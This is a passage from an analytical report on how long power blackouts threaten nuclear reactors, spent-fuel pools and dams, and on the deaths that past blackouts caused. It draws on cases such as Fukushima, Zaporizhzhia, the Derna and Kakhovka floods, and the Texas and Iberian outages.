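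The batteries and the steam-driven pump work at the same time, so their times can't be added together. When the water falls below the top of the fuel, the zirconium tubes that hold the fuel overheat and react with steam. The reaction releases more heat and produces hydrogen, which can explode. The fuel then melts and may eventually break through the steel vessel.

The later the backups fail, the easier it is to keep the reactor cool. A reactor that loses its diesel generators a week after shutdown gives off heat at about 0.25% of full power, half the rate after one day. Staff then have more time to act and need less water.

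### Fukushima in 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. The three operating reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site, and four of the six reactors lost all AC power. The water also disabled most of their batteries, so operators could not read basic instruments.

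Fuel damage began within hours at the first reactor. Steam-driven pumps cooled the second reactor for almost three days and the third for about a day and a half, but crews did not get other cooling working in time. All three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. Grid power began to return after nine days.

A single working source of power can prevent a meltdown. The earthquake and tsunami also hit Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres from Daiichi, but it kept one outside power line, and all four of its reactors reached a safe, cold state within days. The two remaining reactors at Daiichi survived because one air-cooled diesel generator stayed dry.

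The *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2018 Report* (Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio, 2018) uses Fukushima as a case study of a plant that loses power for a long time. Fukushima illustrates the stages of such an accident well, but it is a poor guide to how often a blackout would cause one, because a loss of grid power doesn't destroy a plant's backups, as the tsunami did within minutes.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to cool their reactors and spent fuel after disasters worse than they were designed for. It also required instruments that show the water level in spent fuel pools remotely. The industry bought portable pumps and generators for each site and set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that aim to deliver more equipment within 24 hours. A 2019 rule made these preparations permanent and required plants to plan for getting outside help.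 The equipment addresses the main failure at Fukushima, because floods or faults at one site are unlikely to disable equipment stored elsewhere. But the pumps and generators need fuel to run, and the NRC's *Long-Term Cooling and Unattended Water Makeup of Spent Fuel Pools* (2012) warned that the depots might not solve the problem of transporting it after a long grid collapse.

### Spent-fuel pools

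Used fuel cools for several years in a pool next to the reactor before the owner can move it to dry casks. The pools have thick concrete walls with a steel lining, and at least 20 feet (6 metres) of water covers the fuel, according to the NRC. Dry casks need no electricity because air flowing past them carries away the heat.

Suppose a pool holds 1,500 tonnes of water at 40°C and its fuel gives off 3 megawatts of heat. Without cooling, the water would start to boil after about a day and a half and then lose about 115 tonnes a day. If half of the water is above the fuel, the fuel would stay covered for about eight days after cooling stopped. This agrees with the NRC's 2012 estimate that fuel usually stays covered for a week or more. A pool that has just received a whole reactor core could boil within a day, while one with only old fuel might take weeks.

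Refilling the spent fuel pool is enough to protect the fuel, even if the water is boiling. The pool is open at the top, so a diesel fire pump or a hose can refill it, as long as the pool doesn't leak and people can still get close enough. At Fukushima, many experts feared that the fourth reactor's pool had boiled dry, but its fuel had stayed under water.

If the fuel did become uncovered, its zirconium tubes could catch fire and release large amounts of radioactive caesium. In 2001 the NRC estimated the chance of such a fire at a closed plant at no more than a few in a million per year. Its 2014 study of one pool at an operating plant put the chance of a release caused by a severe earthquake at about one in ten million per year or less. Researchers at Princeton University and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, replied that the NRC had left out terrorism and underestimated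 the damage. They calculated that one large fire could force millions of people to move.

Neither NRC figure is of much use for estimating the risk from a long blackout, because both come from studies mainly of earthquakes and other accidents at single sites, where help can come from outside. In a month-long blackout, the risk depends mostly on whether someone keeps refilling the pool.

### Zaporizhzhia's repeated losses of power

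Zaporizhzhia in southern Ukraine is Europe's largest nuclear plant, and Russia has controlled it since March 2022. It had ten outside power lines before the war but only one from May 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia loses off-site power for first time in 19 months*.

On 23 September 2025, Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant lost all outside power for the tenth time in the war. It relied on diesel generators for a month, until crews repaired a line during a local ceasefire that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had spent weeks negotiating. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi called the reliance on diesel "not sustainable", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia*.

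The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant lost outside power for the twelfth time on 13 December 2025, for just over two hours (IAEA, *Update 333*). It lost outside power sixteen more times in the next twelve months, including an 18-day outage that ended in September 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days*, 2026). Its main 750,000-volt line has been out of service since 24 March 2026, so the plant has depended on a single smaller line (Xinhua, *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*, 2026).

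That line failed again on 25 November 2026, causing the 28th loss of outside power. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that four of the plant's 19 emergency diesels started and that staff later stopped two of them to save fuel. Staff also turned off the site's heating and all the pumps that cool the reactors, leaving only the pool pumps at two units running. The coolant was within normal limits but warming, so they planned to restart the reactor pumps from time to time. The IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days.

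On 1 December the plant said it had received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March. That is about 120,000 litres, which would supply 4 megawatts for less than five days. A ninth local ceasefire began on 5 December. Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reported that crews had completed crucial repairs, but still described the plant as running on diesel.

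Diesel generators kept the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant safe for a month in a war zone, but its six reactors haven't generated electricity since 2022. After four years, decay heat is only around 0.01% of full power. For a reactor of this size, that is about 0.3 megawatts, enough to boil off roughly 10 tonnes of water a day. Staff could therefore switch off pumps that a recently shut-down reactor would need. Even so, the IAEA warned in 2025 that the fuel could melt if all power failed for long enough (UN News, 2025).

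Fuel deliveries and repairs depended on negotiations between the two armies. In a nationwide blackout, nobody would need to arrange a ceasefire, but dozens of plants might need fuel and repairs at once.

### Would a continental blackout melt down many reactors?

Stuckenberg and colleagues, who belong to the task force that criticized EPRI's study of nuclear pulses, warn that in some cases plants would have "roughly 16 hours of battery power" to cool reactors and pools. In the worst case, they say, a blackout would risk meltdowns at about 60 American sites with 99 reactors and more than 60,000 tonnes of spent fuel in pools. The Foundation for Resilient Societies has claimed that thousands of square miles around scores of plants could become uninhabitable for centuries.

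The 16-hour figure applies only if the diesel generators fail or run out of fuel. If they work, as they have at Zaporizhzhia, the diesel stored on site lasts at least several days. In the 2003 blackout, nine American reactors shut down automatically, and none suffered damage to its nuclear fuel.

After a week, plants would need fuel deliveries. If 60 sites each ran 10 megawatts of emergency equipment, each site would burn about 65,000 litres a day, or two tanker loads. The country would then need about 120 tanker loads a day for its nuclear plants, a small share of the 1,900 that widespread use of backup generators could require. Officials could give nuclear plants priority as long as deliveries were still possible.

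A plant running short of fuel could also use much less of it. A week after shutdown, the 3,000-megawatt reactor needs about 3 litres of cooling water a second. Even against twenty times atmospheric pressure, pumping that much takes only about 6 kilowatts, so a small diesel pump could do it on roughly 100 litres of fuel a day. Staff would first have to lower the reactor's pressure, and they would also have to let steam escape and find enough water. The spent fuel pools and instruments would need some power too. But a fuel shortage that stopped the large generators wouldn't necessarily cause a meltdown.

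#### The petition on long outages

The Foundation for Resilient Societies petitioned the NRC on 14 March 2011, during the Fukushima accident. It wanted every plant to be able to cool its spent fuel for two years after a solar storm, without operators or fuel deliveries. It argued that after more than a month without grid power, the pools would probably boil dry and the spent fuel would catch fire.

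In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that a solar storm like the one in 1859 happens once every 153 to 500 years, which is not rare compared with other hazards that plants must withstand. It said that the resulting outage might outlast the backup generator fuel on site and disrupt normal deliveries, and that it could not dismiss the risk of core damage at several sites. The NRC thus disagreed with the nuclear industry's trade group, which had called the scenario speculative.

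The chance that such a storm would cause a long, widespread outage was unknown. If it is 1%, the combined risk is about one in 15,000 to one in 50,000 a year, and at 10% the risk is ten times as high.

The NRC rejected the rest of the petition in May 2025, saying that a solar storm might cause local grid failures but was unlikely to cause a long, widespread one. It cited better forecasts, new grid standards and the fact that more than 80% of the highest-voltage transformers can resist storm currents. It also relied on the seven days of fuel, existing delivery contracts and government help.

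The NRC was right to reject the demand that plants be able to go two years without people or deliveries, which is far more than any plausible outage would require. Its case on fuel is weaker, because contracts and emergency plans show that suppliers and officials intend to deliver, but not that they could supply every plant during a continental blackout. The NRC also cites the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence that staff could keep working, but the roads, telephones and grid all worked during the pandemic.

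In 2012, the NRC doubted the grid industry's reassurances partly because the industry planned for storms expected once in a century, while nuclear regulators consider much rarer events. Yet the grid standard the NRC relied on in 2025 still uses a once-in-a-century storm. Better knowledge of transformers may justify the change of view, but the NRC did not publish a new probability for a long outage. It also wrote little in its reply about an enemy who keeps attacking the grid.

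#### The studies of nuclear pulses

A nuclear electromagnetic pulse could disable a plant's backups as well as the grid. *The Effects of Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) on Nuclear Power Plants*, an early study by Barnes, Manweiler and Davis, found that the most likely result was an unscheduled shutdown. The pulse could also trigger some safety systems unnecessarily and prolong the shutdown. Ericson, Strawe and colleagues then examined one plant's safety systems for the NRC, which concluded in 1983 that plants could still shut down safely.

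The NRC returned to the question in 2007 because plants had installed more digital equipment. The new review, completed in 2009, reached the same conclusion, and so did a 2010 study of solar storms, according to an NRC (2011) letter to Congress.

Critics say this work relied too much on calculation. *Déjà Vu, When Will We Protect our Nuclear Power Plants?* (2019), from the American advocacy group High Frontier, quotes an exchange in which the NRC expected the design of plant buildings to keep strong fields out. The task force replied that nobody had tested this. Graham, Woolsey and Pry (2019) accuse the NRC and two government departments of undermining federal policy on pulses.

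The request for tests is reasonable, since cables can carry a pulse into a building and a study of one plant may not apply to all of them. A plant also needs weeks of cooling after a safe shutdown. But the critics haven't shown that a pulse would disable every diesel generator, steam-driven pump and portable pump at dozens of sites. Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio (2019) base the conclusions of *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2.0 2019 Report* partly on war games and describe those conclusions as the main authors' opinions, not a consensus. Woolsey also co-wrote the article with Graham and Pry, so the report and the article aren't fully independent.

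Dozens of meltdowns in the first few days look very unlikely after a solar storm or an ordinary grid failure. They are harder to rule out after a nuclear attack that damages backup power and blocks deliveries for weeks. Plants would run short of fuel at different times, so officials could send help to the most urgent cases first.

### Why safety systems stay off outside networks

A cyberattack could also threaten several plants at once if the same intruder could reach their safety systems. Designers therefore keep the equipment that shuts down a reactor and starts its cooling separate from the internet, the company's office network and, as far as possible, the plant's normal controls. Managers can still get readings from this equipment through one-way links. The separation also stops an ordinary software fault from spreading to the backups.

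The NRC has required American plants to protect these systems since 2009. Plants finished their programmes between 2017 and 2020, and inspectors check them every two years. Some risk remains, because staff and suppliers bring in laptops, spare parts and software updates. An attacker who can't reach the safety systems can still cut off a plant's outside power by attacking the grid, which leaves the plant dependent on its diesel generators.

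### Radiation deaths and blackout deaths

Radiation would probably cause only a small share of the deaths in a blackout long enough for many reactors to melt down. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, and Japan's government has attributed one worker's later death from cancer to the accident. More than 2,000 people in the region, many of them elderly or ill, died from the effects of evacuation and displacement. But the wind carried most of the radioactive material out to sea, so a similar release elsewhere could expose more people to radiation.

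The 1986 Chernobyl accident released much more radioactive material. About 30 people died within months, and a UN-backed group later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. Estimates for all of Europe reach 16,000 or more. If 20 American sites each caused 4,000 deaths, the total would be 80,000, mostly from cancer over several decades. If all 60 sites each caused 16,000, the total would be 960,000.

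A blackout that killed 1% of Americans would cause more than three million deaths, most of them within months. Any blackout that kept diesel from nuclear plants for weeks would probably also keep it from hospitals and waterworks, which usually store less.

The estimates from Chernobyl could be too low for such a disaster. People without power or telephones might not hear warnings or be able to leave, and fires in several fuel pools could release more caesium than Chernobyl did. Contamination could also keep repair crews away from power lines and substations, which would prolong the blackout and cause more deaths from its other effects.

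## Dams

Dams, like nuclear plants, need people to keep them safe whether or not the grid is working. The water behind a dam can drown people downstream, and it is also a store of energy that grid operators can call on quickly. A hydropower plant's output is

P = η × ρ × g × Q × H

where η is the plant's efficiency (usually about 0.9), ρ the density of water, g the acceleration due to gravity, Q the flow through the turbines and H the height the water falls. A flow of 100 cubic metres a second falling 100 metres gives about 88 megawatts. Operators can change the flow within a minute or so, which makes hydropower useful for balancing supply and demand, and many hydropower plants can start without outside electricity after a blackout.

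A grid can lose hydropower without a flood downstream. In 2009 a turbine at the Sayano-Shushenskaya dam in Siberia broke loose and water filled the machine hall. The dam held, but the accident killed 75 people and disabled the 6,400-megawatt plant.

### Opening a gate and breaching a dam

American regulators try to prevent both the failure and the "mis-operation" of dams, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Dam Safety Program* (2023). An attacker needs very different means to cause each. Electric motors move many floodgates and valves, and at some dams operators control the motors from a distant control room. Someone who takes over the control system may therefore be able to open a gate, but can't use it to command a hole in the dam itself.

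The difference in flow is large. For water pouring freely over a broad edge, engineers use the approximation

Q = 1.7 × b × h^1.5

where Q is the flow in cubic metres a second, b the width of the opening in metres and h the depth of water above its lower edge. A gate 10 metres wide with 5 metres of water above its sill releases about 190 cubic metres a second. A breach 100 metres wide and 30 metres deep would at first release about 28,000, nearly 150 times as much.

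Opening a gate can still kill people. In June 2014, 24 students drowned in the Beas River in northern India after a hydropower dam upstream released water without adequate warning. But staff can close a gate again, and designers usually size it so the river below can carry the flow.

A dam breach generally requires overtopping, structural failure or explosives. Water that flows over an earth or rockfill dam can wash it away within hours, while concrete dams withstand overtopping better. Water can also seep through a dam or its foundations and carry material away from inside.

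Gates that stay shut during a flood can cause overtopping, as they did at the Braskereidfoss dam in Norway in August 2023. AFP's *Norway dam breached after heavy rains* (2023) reported that the floodgates had failed to open, but investigators later found no technical fault. *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023), by the dam's owner, Hafslund Eco Vannkraft, explains that nobody was on site that night and that operators at a control centre in Lillehammer missed several alarms while they dealt with emergencies elsewhere. The river flowed over the dam and flooded the power station, the gate motors and the emergency generator, which stood four metres below the top of the dam. The water eventually broke through the embankment.

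Braskereidfoss had no automatic system to open its gates, so only one operator's action could keep a rising river from overtopping the dam. An attacker who hid the alarms during a flood might have had the same effect as an inattentive operator, but only in extreme weather and if nobody at the dam noticed the water for hours. The owner plans to install an emergency regulator, which would help against inattention and might also help against intruders if they can't reach it through the same network.

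A long blackout could also leave spillway gates without power. Many dams have backup generators or a way to raise the gates by hand, and others have ungated spillways, which water flows over without any intervention. Gated dams with dead batteries and no diesel would be in the most danger if heavy rain fell during the blackout.

### Intrusions on record

No known cyberattack has breached a dam. In the best-known American case, an intruder repeatedly broke into the computers that run the Bowman Avenue dam, a small flood-control dam in Rye Brook, New York, between 28 August and 18 September 2013. He could read the water level, the temperature and the status of the sluice gate. The US Justice Department, quoted by eWeek, said he would normally have been able to operate the gate too, but workers had disconnected it for maintenance.

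In March 2016, American prosecutors charged Hamid Firoozi, one of seven alleged hackers with ties to the Iranian government. Officials said he could have flooded parts of the city of Rye if the dam's gate had been working, according to the Juneau Empire. That probably depended on the weather, since a small flood-control dam tends to hold little water between storms. Fixing the breached technology cost $30,000, Mid-Hudson News (2016) reported.

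On 7 April 2025, hackers fully opened a valve on a dam at Bremanger in western Norway, and nobody noticed for four hours. WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025) puts the extra flow at 497 litres a second, in a riverbed that could carry 20,000. The valve released about 7,200 cubic metres of water in total, roughly three Olympic swimming pools, and nobody was hurt. The dam mainly serves fish farming, according to Water Power Magazine, so the attack didn't threaten Norway's electricity supply.

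The hackers apparently got in through an internet-connected control panel with weak login details (Infosecurity Magazine's *The Evolving Cybersecurity Challenge for Critical Infrastructure*). A video of the incident appeared on Telegram the same day, which suggests they wanted publicity more than a flood. The head of Norway's security service blamed Russian hackers and said such operations aim to spread fear. Russia's embassy called her statement unfounded (Adomaitis and Fouché's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*, 2025).

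Illinois officials have reported an "apparent cyberattack" on the Algonquin Dam on the Fox River. Staff acted at once to block unauthorised access and kept the dam running, according to CBS News' *Illinois officials investigating "apparent cyberattack" on Monday at Algonquin Dam*. The state hasn't said whether the attackers reached the controls or only office computers (Hindustan Times' *Illinois investigates apparent cyberattack on Algonquin Dam on Fox River*).

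These cases show that intruders can reach a gate or valve at a poorly protected small dam. They are weak evidence about large dams, which more often have staff on site and several gates with separate local controls. But one valve stood open unnoticed for four hours, and a larger valve open that long at a dam above a town could have released enough water to drown people.

### What decides how many people die

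Physical failures give a better idea of what a breach can do.

| Event | Water released | Warning | People who left their homes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kakhovka, Ukraine, June 2023 | Most of about 18 billion m³ | None before the breach, but the flood took more than a day to peak in Kherson city | Thousands in the first days | Dozens by official counts, probably hundreds |
| Derna, Libya, September 2023 | About 30 million m³ | Storm forecasts days ahead, but no effective warning that the dams would fail | More than 40,000, including people who fled flooding elsewhere | Nearly 6,000 confirmed, with thousands more missing |
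| Oroville, California, February 2017 | No uncontrolled release from the lake | Officials feared a failure within about an hour | Nearly 200,000 | None |

The Kakhovka dam released hundreds of times as much water as the two dams above Derna but probably killed far fewer people. Below Kakhovka the Dnipro spreads over a wide, flat plain, and many residents had already fled the war. At Derna the water came down a narrow valley through the middle of the city while people were asleep.

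Officials made the situation worse in both places. In Derna, some people were told to leave and others to stay indoors. In occupied Nova Kakhovka, the Russian-installed mayor at first denied that anything had happened to the dam. Occupation officials reported 59 deaths on the Russian-held bank, but an Associated Press investigation concluded that hundreds had died in the town of Oleshky alone.

In 1999, Wayne Graham, an engineer at the US Bureau of Reclamation, used records of past dam failures and floods to estimate death rates. For a flood that destroys houses but doesn't sweep the whole area clean, he suggested that about 15% of the people in its path would die if they had no warning, and about 1% if they had more than an hour's warning and clearly understood the danger. These rates are rough because they varied widely between events, but the difference is large enough that a working telephone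 network can matter as much as the volume of water. In a long blackout, many people would have no way to receive a warning.

Oroville, the tallest dam in the United States, shows how useful working gates are. Its main spillway broke up during heavy releases in February 2017, and operators reduced the flow to limit the damage. The lake then rose over an emergency spillway that had never been used, and the water began to erode the hillside towards the low concrete weir at its top. The main dam was never close to failing, but a collapse of the weir could have released a huge flood, so officials ordered an evacuation on the afternoon of 12 February. Operators reopened the gates of the broken main spillway, which lowered the lake within hours, and residents could return two days later.

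The causes of the other two failures were also physical. Engineers had known about defects in the Derna dams for years, and contractors abandoned repairs in 2011. Seismic data and the design of the Kakhovka dam point to an explosion inside it. Russian forces controlled the dam, but Russia denies responsibility.

### When one failure causes another

A dam can fail because one upstream has failed. Suppose a lower reservoir has room for another 10 million cubic metres and its spillway can pass 1,000 cubic metres a second. If a breach upstream sends down 3,000 a second, the reservoir fills at 2,000 a second and overflows after about 83 minutes. If the overflow destroys the lower dam, the water stored behind it joins the flood.

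At Derna, the upper dam collapsed and the flood overwhelmed a much smaller one just above the city. In August 1975, a typhoon caused 62 dams to fail in the Chinese province of Henan, including the large Banqiao dam. Estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to more than 200,000, and the higher figures include later deaths from disease and hunger. The storm had cut communications, so many villages had no warning.

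A large, partly empty reservoir can stop a sequence of dam failures by absorbing the flood. Kakhovka was the lowest of six large dams on the Dnipro, so there were no other dams downstream.

The loss of the Kakhovka reservoir left hundreds of thousands of people without piped water. It also affected the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which drew its cooling water from the reservoir. Within days the water was too low for the plant's pumps. The reactors had already stopped generating, and a separate cooling pond held enough water for several months. Staff later drilled 11 wells, which supply about 250 cubic metres an hour, enough for reactors that are shut down. At full power, the six reactors would evaporate about 10,000 cubic metres an hour, so the plant would need another large source of water to run normally again.

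### Who checks security at American dams

The United States divides dams into three classes of hazard potential. A dam is rated high if its failure or mis-operation would probably kill someone, and roughly one in six American dams has that rating. The rating depends on who lives downstream, so it doesn't indicate whether the dam is sound or its computers are secure. Norway also classifies dams by the consequences of failure. The Braskereidfoss dam was in a low class, and its operator, Hafslund Eco Vannkraft, admitted that the dam's last safety reassessment had not examined the reliability of the gates well enough.

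FERC, the federal energy regulator, oversees both safety and security at hydropower dams that the federal government doesn't own. That is about 2,500 of the country's 91,827 dams, or less than 3%, according to CyberScoop (2024). The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation oversee their own dams. State agencies oversee most of the rest, and their rules mainly cover the dam's structure. CISA can advise owners but not compel them. Neither Bowman Avenue nor Algonquin appears to generate power, so both probably fall outside FERC's authority.

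Even FERC had done little to check dams' cybersecurity by April 2024, when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the subject. It had only four employees working on it and had not updated its requirements since 2016, according to SC Media's *US dam cybersecurity severely lacking*. The subcommittee's chairman, Ron Wyden, said that dams producing over half of non-federal power had never had a cybersecurity audit, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft report signals ‘great concern’ for dam cybersecurity, top FERC official says* (2024). He must have meant hydropower, since all American dams produce only about 6% of the country's electricity. SC Media made the stronger claim that FERC had audited none of the country's dams.

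Terry Turpin, who ran FERC's office of energy projects, told the senators that new guidance could be ready within nine months. He also worried that the sector relied heavily on Microsoft, after a government review had blamed the company's failures for a Chinese espionage campaign. Dams on different rivers could share a weakness by using the same software, although a flaw in office software doesn't by itself give anyone control of a dam's gates.

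Auditors have also criticised how FERC assesses physical risk. After the Oroville evacuation, GAO's *Dam Safety* recommended that FERC analyse risks across all the dams it oversees. That analysis could also help with cybersecurity, because four people can't audit 2,500 dams and would need to start with those where a wrongly opened gate could kill the most people.

### From a regional disaster to a national one

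Dam failures can cause regional disasters, as they did at Derna and Banqiao. Wyden told the hearing that he feared a cyberattack on a private dam could wipe out a small town in the Pacific Northwest. A malicious release of water could kill people in such a town, but destroying the town would usually require breaching the dam. An intruder who opened gates at many dams on the same day would cause many separate floods, each limited by the size of the gates and the water available.

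A dam collapse could be a national disaster where one river supports much of a country. The Mosul Dam in Iraq stands on rock that dissolves in water, so crews have to keep pumping cement into its foundations. The US government warned in 2016 that between 500,000 and 1.47 million people along the Tigris would probably not survive a collapse unless they evacuated. A war or a long blackout that stopped the pumping could raise the risk of collapse even if no one attacked the dam.

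Engineers warned in the 2010s that a collapse of the Kariba Dam, between Zambia and Zimbabwe, could destroy the Cahora Bassa dam downstream, endanger about 3.5 million people and remove around 40% of southern Africa's hydropower. Repairs have since reduced the risk. But Zambia depends so heavily on hydropower that a drought in 2024 cut off many customers for most of the day, even though the dam was intact.

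The threshold for a global catastrophe, ten million deaths, is at least forty times the usual estimates of Banqiao's death toll. Only the failure of a dam holding one of the largest reservoirs above the most crowded valleys, such as those of the Nile or the Yangtze, could plausibly kill close to that many people. Destroying such a dam would take a very large physical attack or a major structural failure, and no public evidence suggests that an intruder in the control system could cause either.

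## What a long blackout does to water, food, health and the economy

A blackout that lasted long enough to threaten reactors and dams would first stop the services people use every day. The most detailed public account of this is *What happens during a blackout*, a 2011 study by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues for the German parliament's technology assessment office. It traces the effects of an outage that covers several federal states and lasts at least two weeks.

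### What stops after hours, days, weeks and months

The table follows their scenario for the first two weeks. The later rows are rougher estimates because they depend on the season and on how much people have stored.

| Time without power | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Landlines, card payments, cash machines, petrol pumps, electric trains, many water pumps; mobile networks overload | Battery radios, hospitals on generators, motorway traffic |
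| 1–3 days | Most mobile service, most pharmacies and surgeries, ventilation on livestock farms, cooling in most food warehouses | Hospitals at reduced capacity, water that flows downhill |
| 4–14 days | Food in shops, many sewers, supplies of insulin, blood products and dialysis fluid, then most hospital care | Emergency wells, state food reserves, field kitchens |
| Weeks | Medicines that people keep at home, water treatment chemicals, spare parts for generators | Stored grain, deliveries to the most important sites |
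| Months | New fertiliser and pesticides, farm machinery without fuel or parts | Farming by hand and with animals |

Water is the most urgent problem, because people survive only a few days without it. Most German waterworks have enough storage and backup power for no more than a few hours. After that, customers get only what flows downhill. Each bar of pressure lifts water about 10 metres, so tall buildings lose their supply early. During the 2003 New York blackout, pumps stopped in buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*.

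When the water supply fails, there is less water to flush the sewers, so waste settles and blocks the pipes. The pumps that lift sewage also often have no backup power. Petermann and colleagues expect the risk of disease to grow. They also expect more fires, as people cook and light their homes with open flames while firefighters have less water.

Shops may run out of food while warehouses still hold some. Few German food warehouses can keep their goods cold for more than two days, and without telephones their managers can't find out which branches need deliveries. Banks can keep paying each other for a long time on backup power, but customers can't reach their banks or withdraw cash. Pigs and poultry kept in groups of several thousand may die within hours if the ventilation fails.

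Hospitals stay open longer than most of the health system, so they fill up with patients from care homes and dialysis centres that have closed. They can't easily discharge these patients to homes without water or heat. The study predicts that medical care will collapse by the end of the first week unless help arrives from outside. Many people also depend on electric medical equipment at home, including someone in 7.6% of New York households, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

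A blackout would affect farms more slowly, and would do more damage to the next harvest if it came just before planting than if it came after the crop was in. Fuel might be easier to find than fertiliser. If American farmers use 50 litres of diesel per hectare on 37 million hectares of maize, they would need about 1.9 billion litres, excluding irrigation and drying. That is roughly three days of the country's normal diesel consumption. Fertiliser factories couldn't restart until both gas and electricity returned.

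Petermann and colleagues concluded that it would be almost impossible to prevent a collapse of society as a whole, but they have much better evidence that individual services would fail. No country like Germany has had such a blackout, and they call many common assumptions about panic and antisocial behaviour dubious. They expect some people to become aggressive and others to cooperate. Telephones and shops depend more on the internet now than they did when the study was published in 2011, so the first day would probably be worse than it describes.

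### How many people past blackouts killed

Officials usually count the deaths that a doctor or coroner has linked to a disaster. Researchers more often estimate excess deaths:

excess deaths = recorded deaths − deaths expected without the disaster

A count of deaths attributed to a blackout misses a fatal heart attack that no one connected to a failed oxygen machine. An estimate of excess deaths includes it, but random variation in the number of deaths can hide a small effect or look like one.

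*Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the August 2003 blackout led to about 90 excess deaths in New York, using a statistical model of deaths from 1987 to 2005 that adjusted for weather, season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%). Mortality stayed elevated for the rest of the month, so the blackout didn't just hasten deaths that would have happened a few days later. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists possible reasons for the deaths, including the strain of climbing stairs when lifts stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

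Estimates of how many people died in the Texas storm of February 2021 differ by a factor of three, depending on the method used. The state health department confirmed 246 deaths, counting only those that a medical certifier had verified as linked to the storm (Texas DSHS (2021)). Hypothermia caused most of them. The department attributed 10% to worsened existing illness, 9% to road accidents and 8% to carbon monoxide, according to The Texas Tribune (2022).

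BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated that Texas had 702 excess deaths in a single week, with a range of 426 to 978. It compared that week's deaths, excluding those from Covid-19, with the number expected from the 2015–2019 pattern. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who studies excess mortality, later estimated 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). He found no similar rise in neighbouring states that had bad weather but kept their power, so he attributes most of the deaths to the outage. His inference is reasonable, though the cold wasn't identical everywhere. The method is also too coarse for smaller disasters. BuzzFeed News saw no clear excess in Texas after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, which killed about a hundred people there.

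Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, and parts of the island had no power for months. The government first counted 64 deaths. *THE GRAVE YARD DOESN’T LIE* (2021), a blog's copy of a BuzzFeed News article, recounts that the authorities accepted a later estimate by George Washington University researchers of 2,975 excess deaths between September and February. The researchers used death records and allowed for the many people who had left the island. A team led from Harvard University instead asked 3,299 households about deaths and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a range of 793 to 8,498. Such a survey can find deaths that officials misclassified, but the range is very wide because each death recorded represents many in the estimate.

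The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal lasted less than a day, in mild weather. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's daily mortality monitoring system to estimate 147 excess deaths over three days, with a range of −35 to 330. Eleven other days in their comparison periods had a higher three-day excess, so they could not tell whether the blackout caused the excess.

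*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days (28 to 300), mostly among women aged 85 or older, and found no clear excess in Portugal. Its models were trained on data from 2010 to 2024 and accounted for temperature, holidays and the pandemic. Over a full week, the Spanish excess was no longer distinguishable from zero. One explanation is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The two teams also disagree about which age group suffered most, so the total is more credible than the breakdown by age.

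| Blackout | Longest outage | Excess deaths | Deaths per million people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | Under a day | 167 | About 4 |
| New York City, 2003 | About a day | 90 | About 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | About four days | 702–814 | About 160–180 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Many months | 2,975 | About 900 |

The rates for Texas and Puerto Rico include deaths that cold or hurricane damage would have caused even without a blackout. Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma allow a better comparison, because some lost power and others hit by the same storm did not. Residents of homes that lost power had roughly 25% higher mortality in the first week and 10% higher over 30 days, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. In Texas, where 231 of 1,174 nursing homes lost power or water, *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing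 Home Residents* also linked the losses to slightly higher mortality.

### Why these death rates can't be scaled up

Applying Puerto Rico's death rate to 335 million Americans gives about 300,000 deaths in six months. Repeating the Texas week for six months gives about 1.5 million, though neither figure is a forecast.

The true figure could be higher because all of these places had help from outside. Ships and aircraft brought Puerto Rico food, fuel and repair crews from the mainland. Texans could drive to a house or a hospital that still had power. A national blackout would remove much of this help, and deaths would probably accelerate when diesel, clean water and medicine ran out. We can learn almost nothing about that stage from data on the first four days of an outage.

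The rate might also fall, because the frailest people die first and the survivors learn to find water, share generators and keep warm in one room. A blackout in a mild spring would also lack the cold that killed so many Texans. Konstantinoudis and Riou warn against generalising even from one short blackout to another.

### Where the claim of 90% deaths comes from

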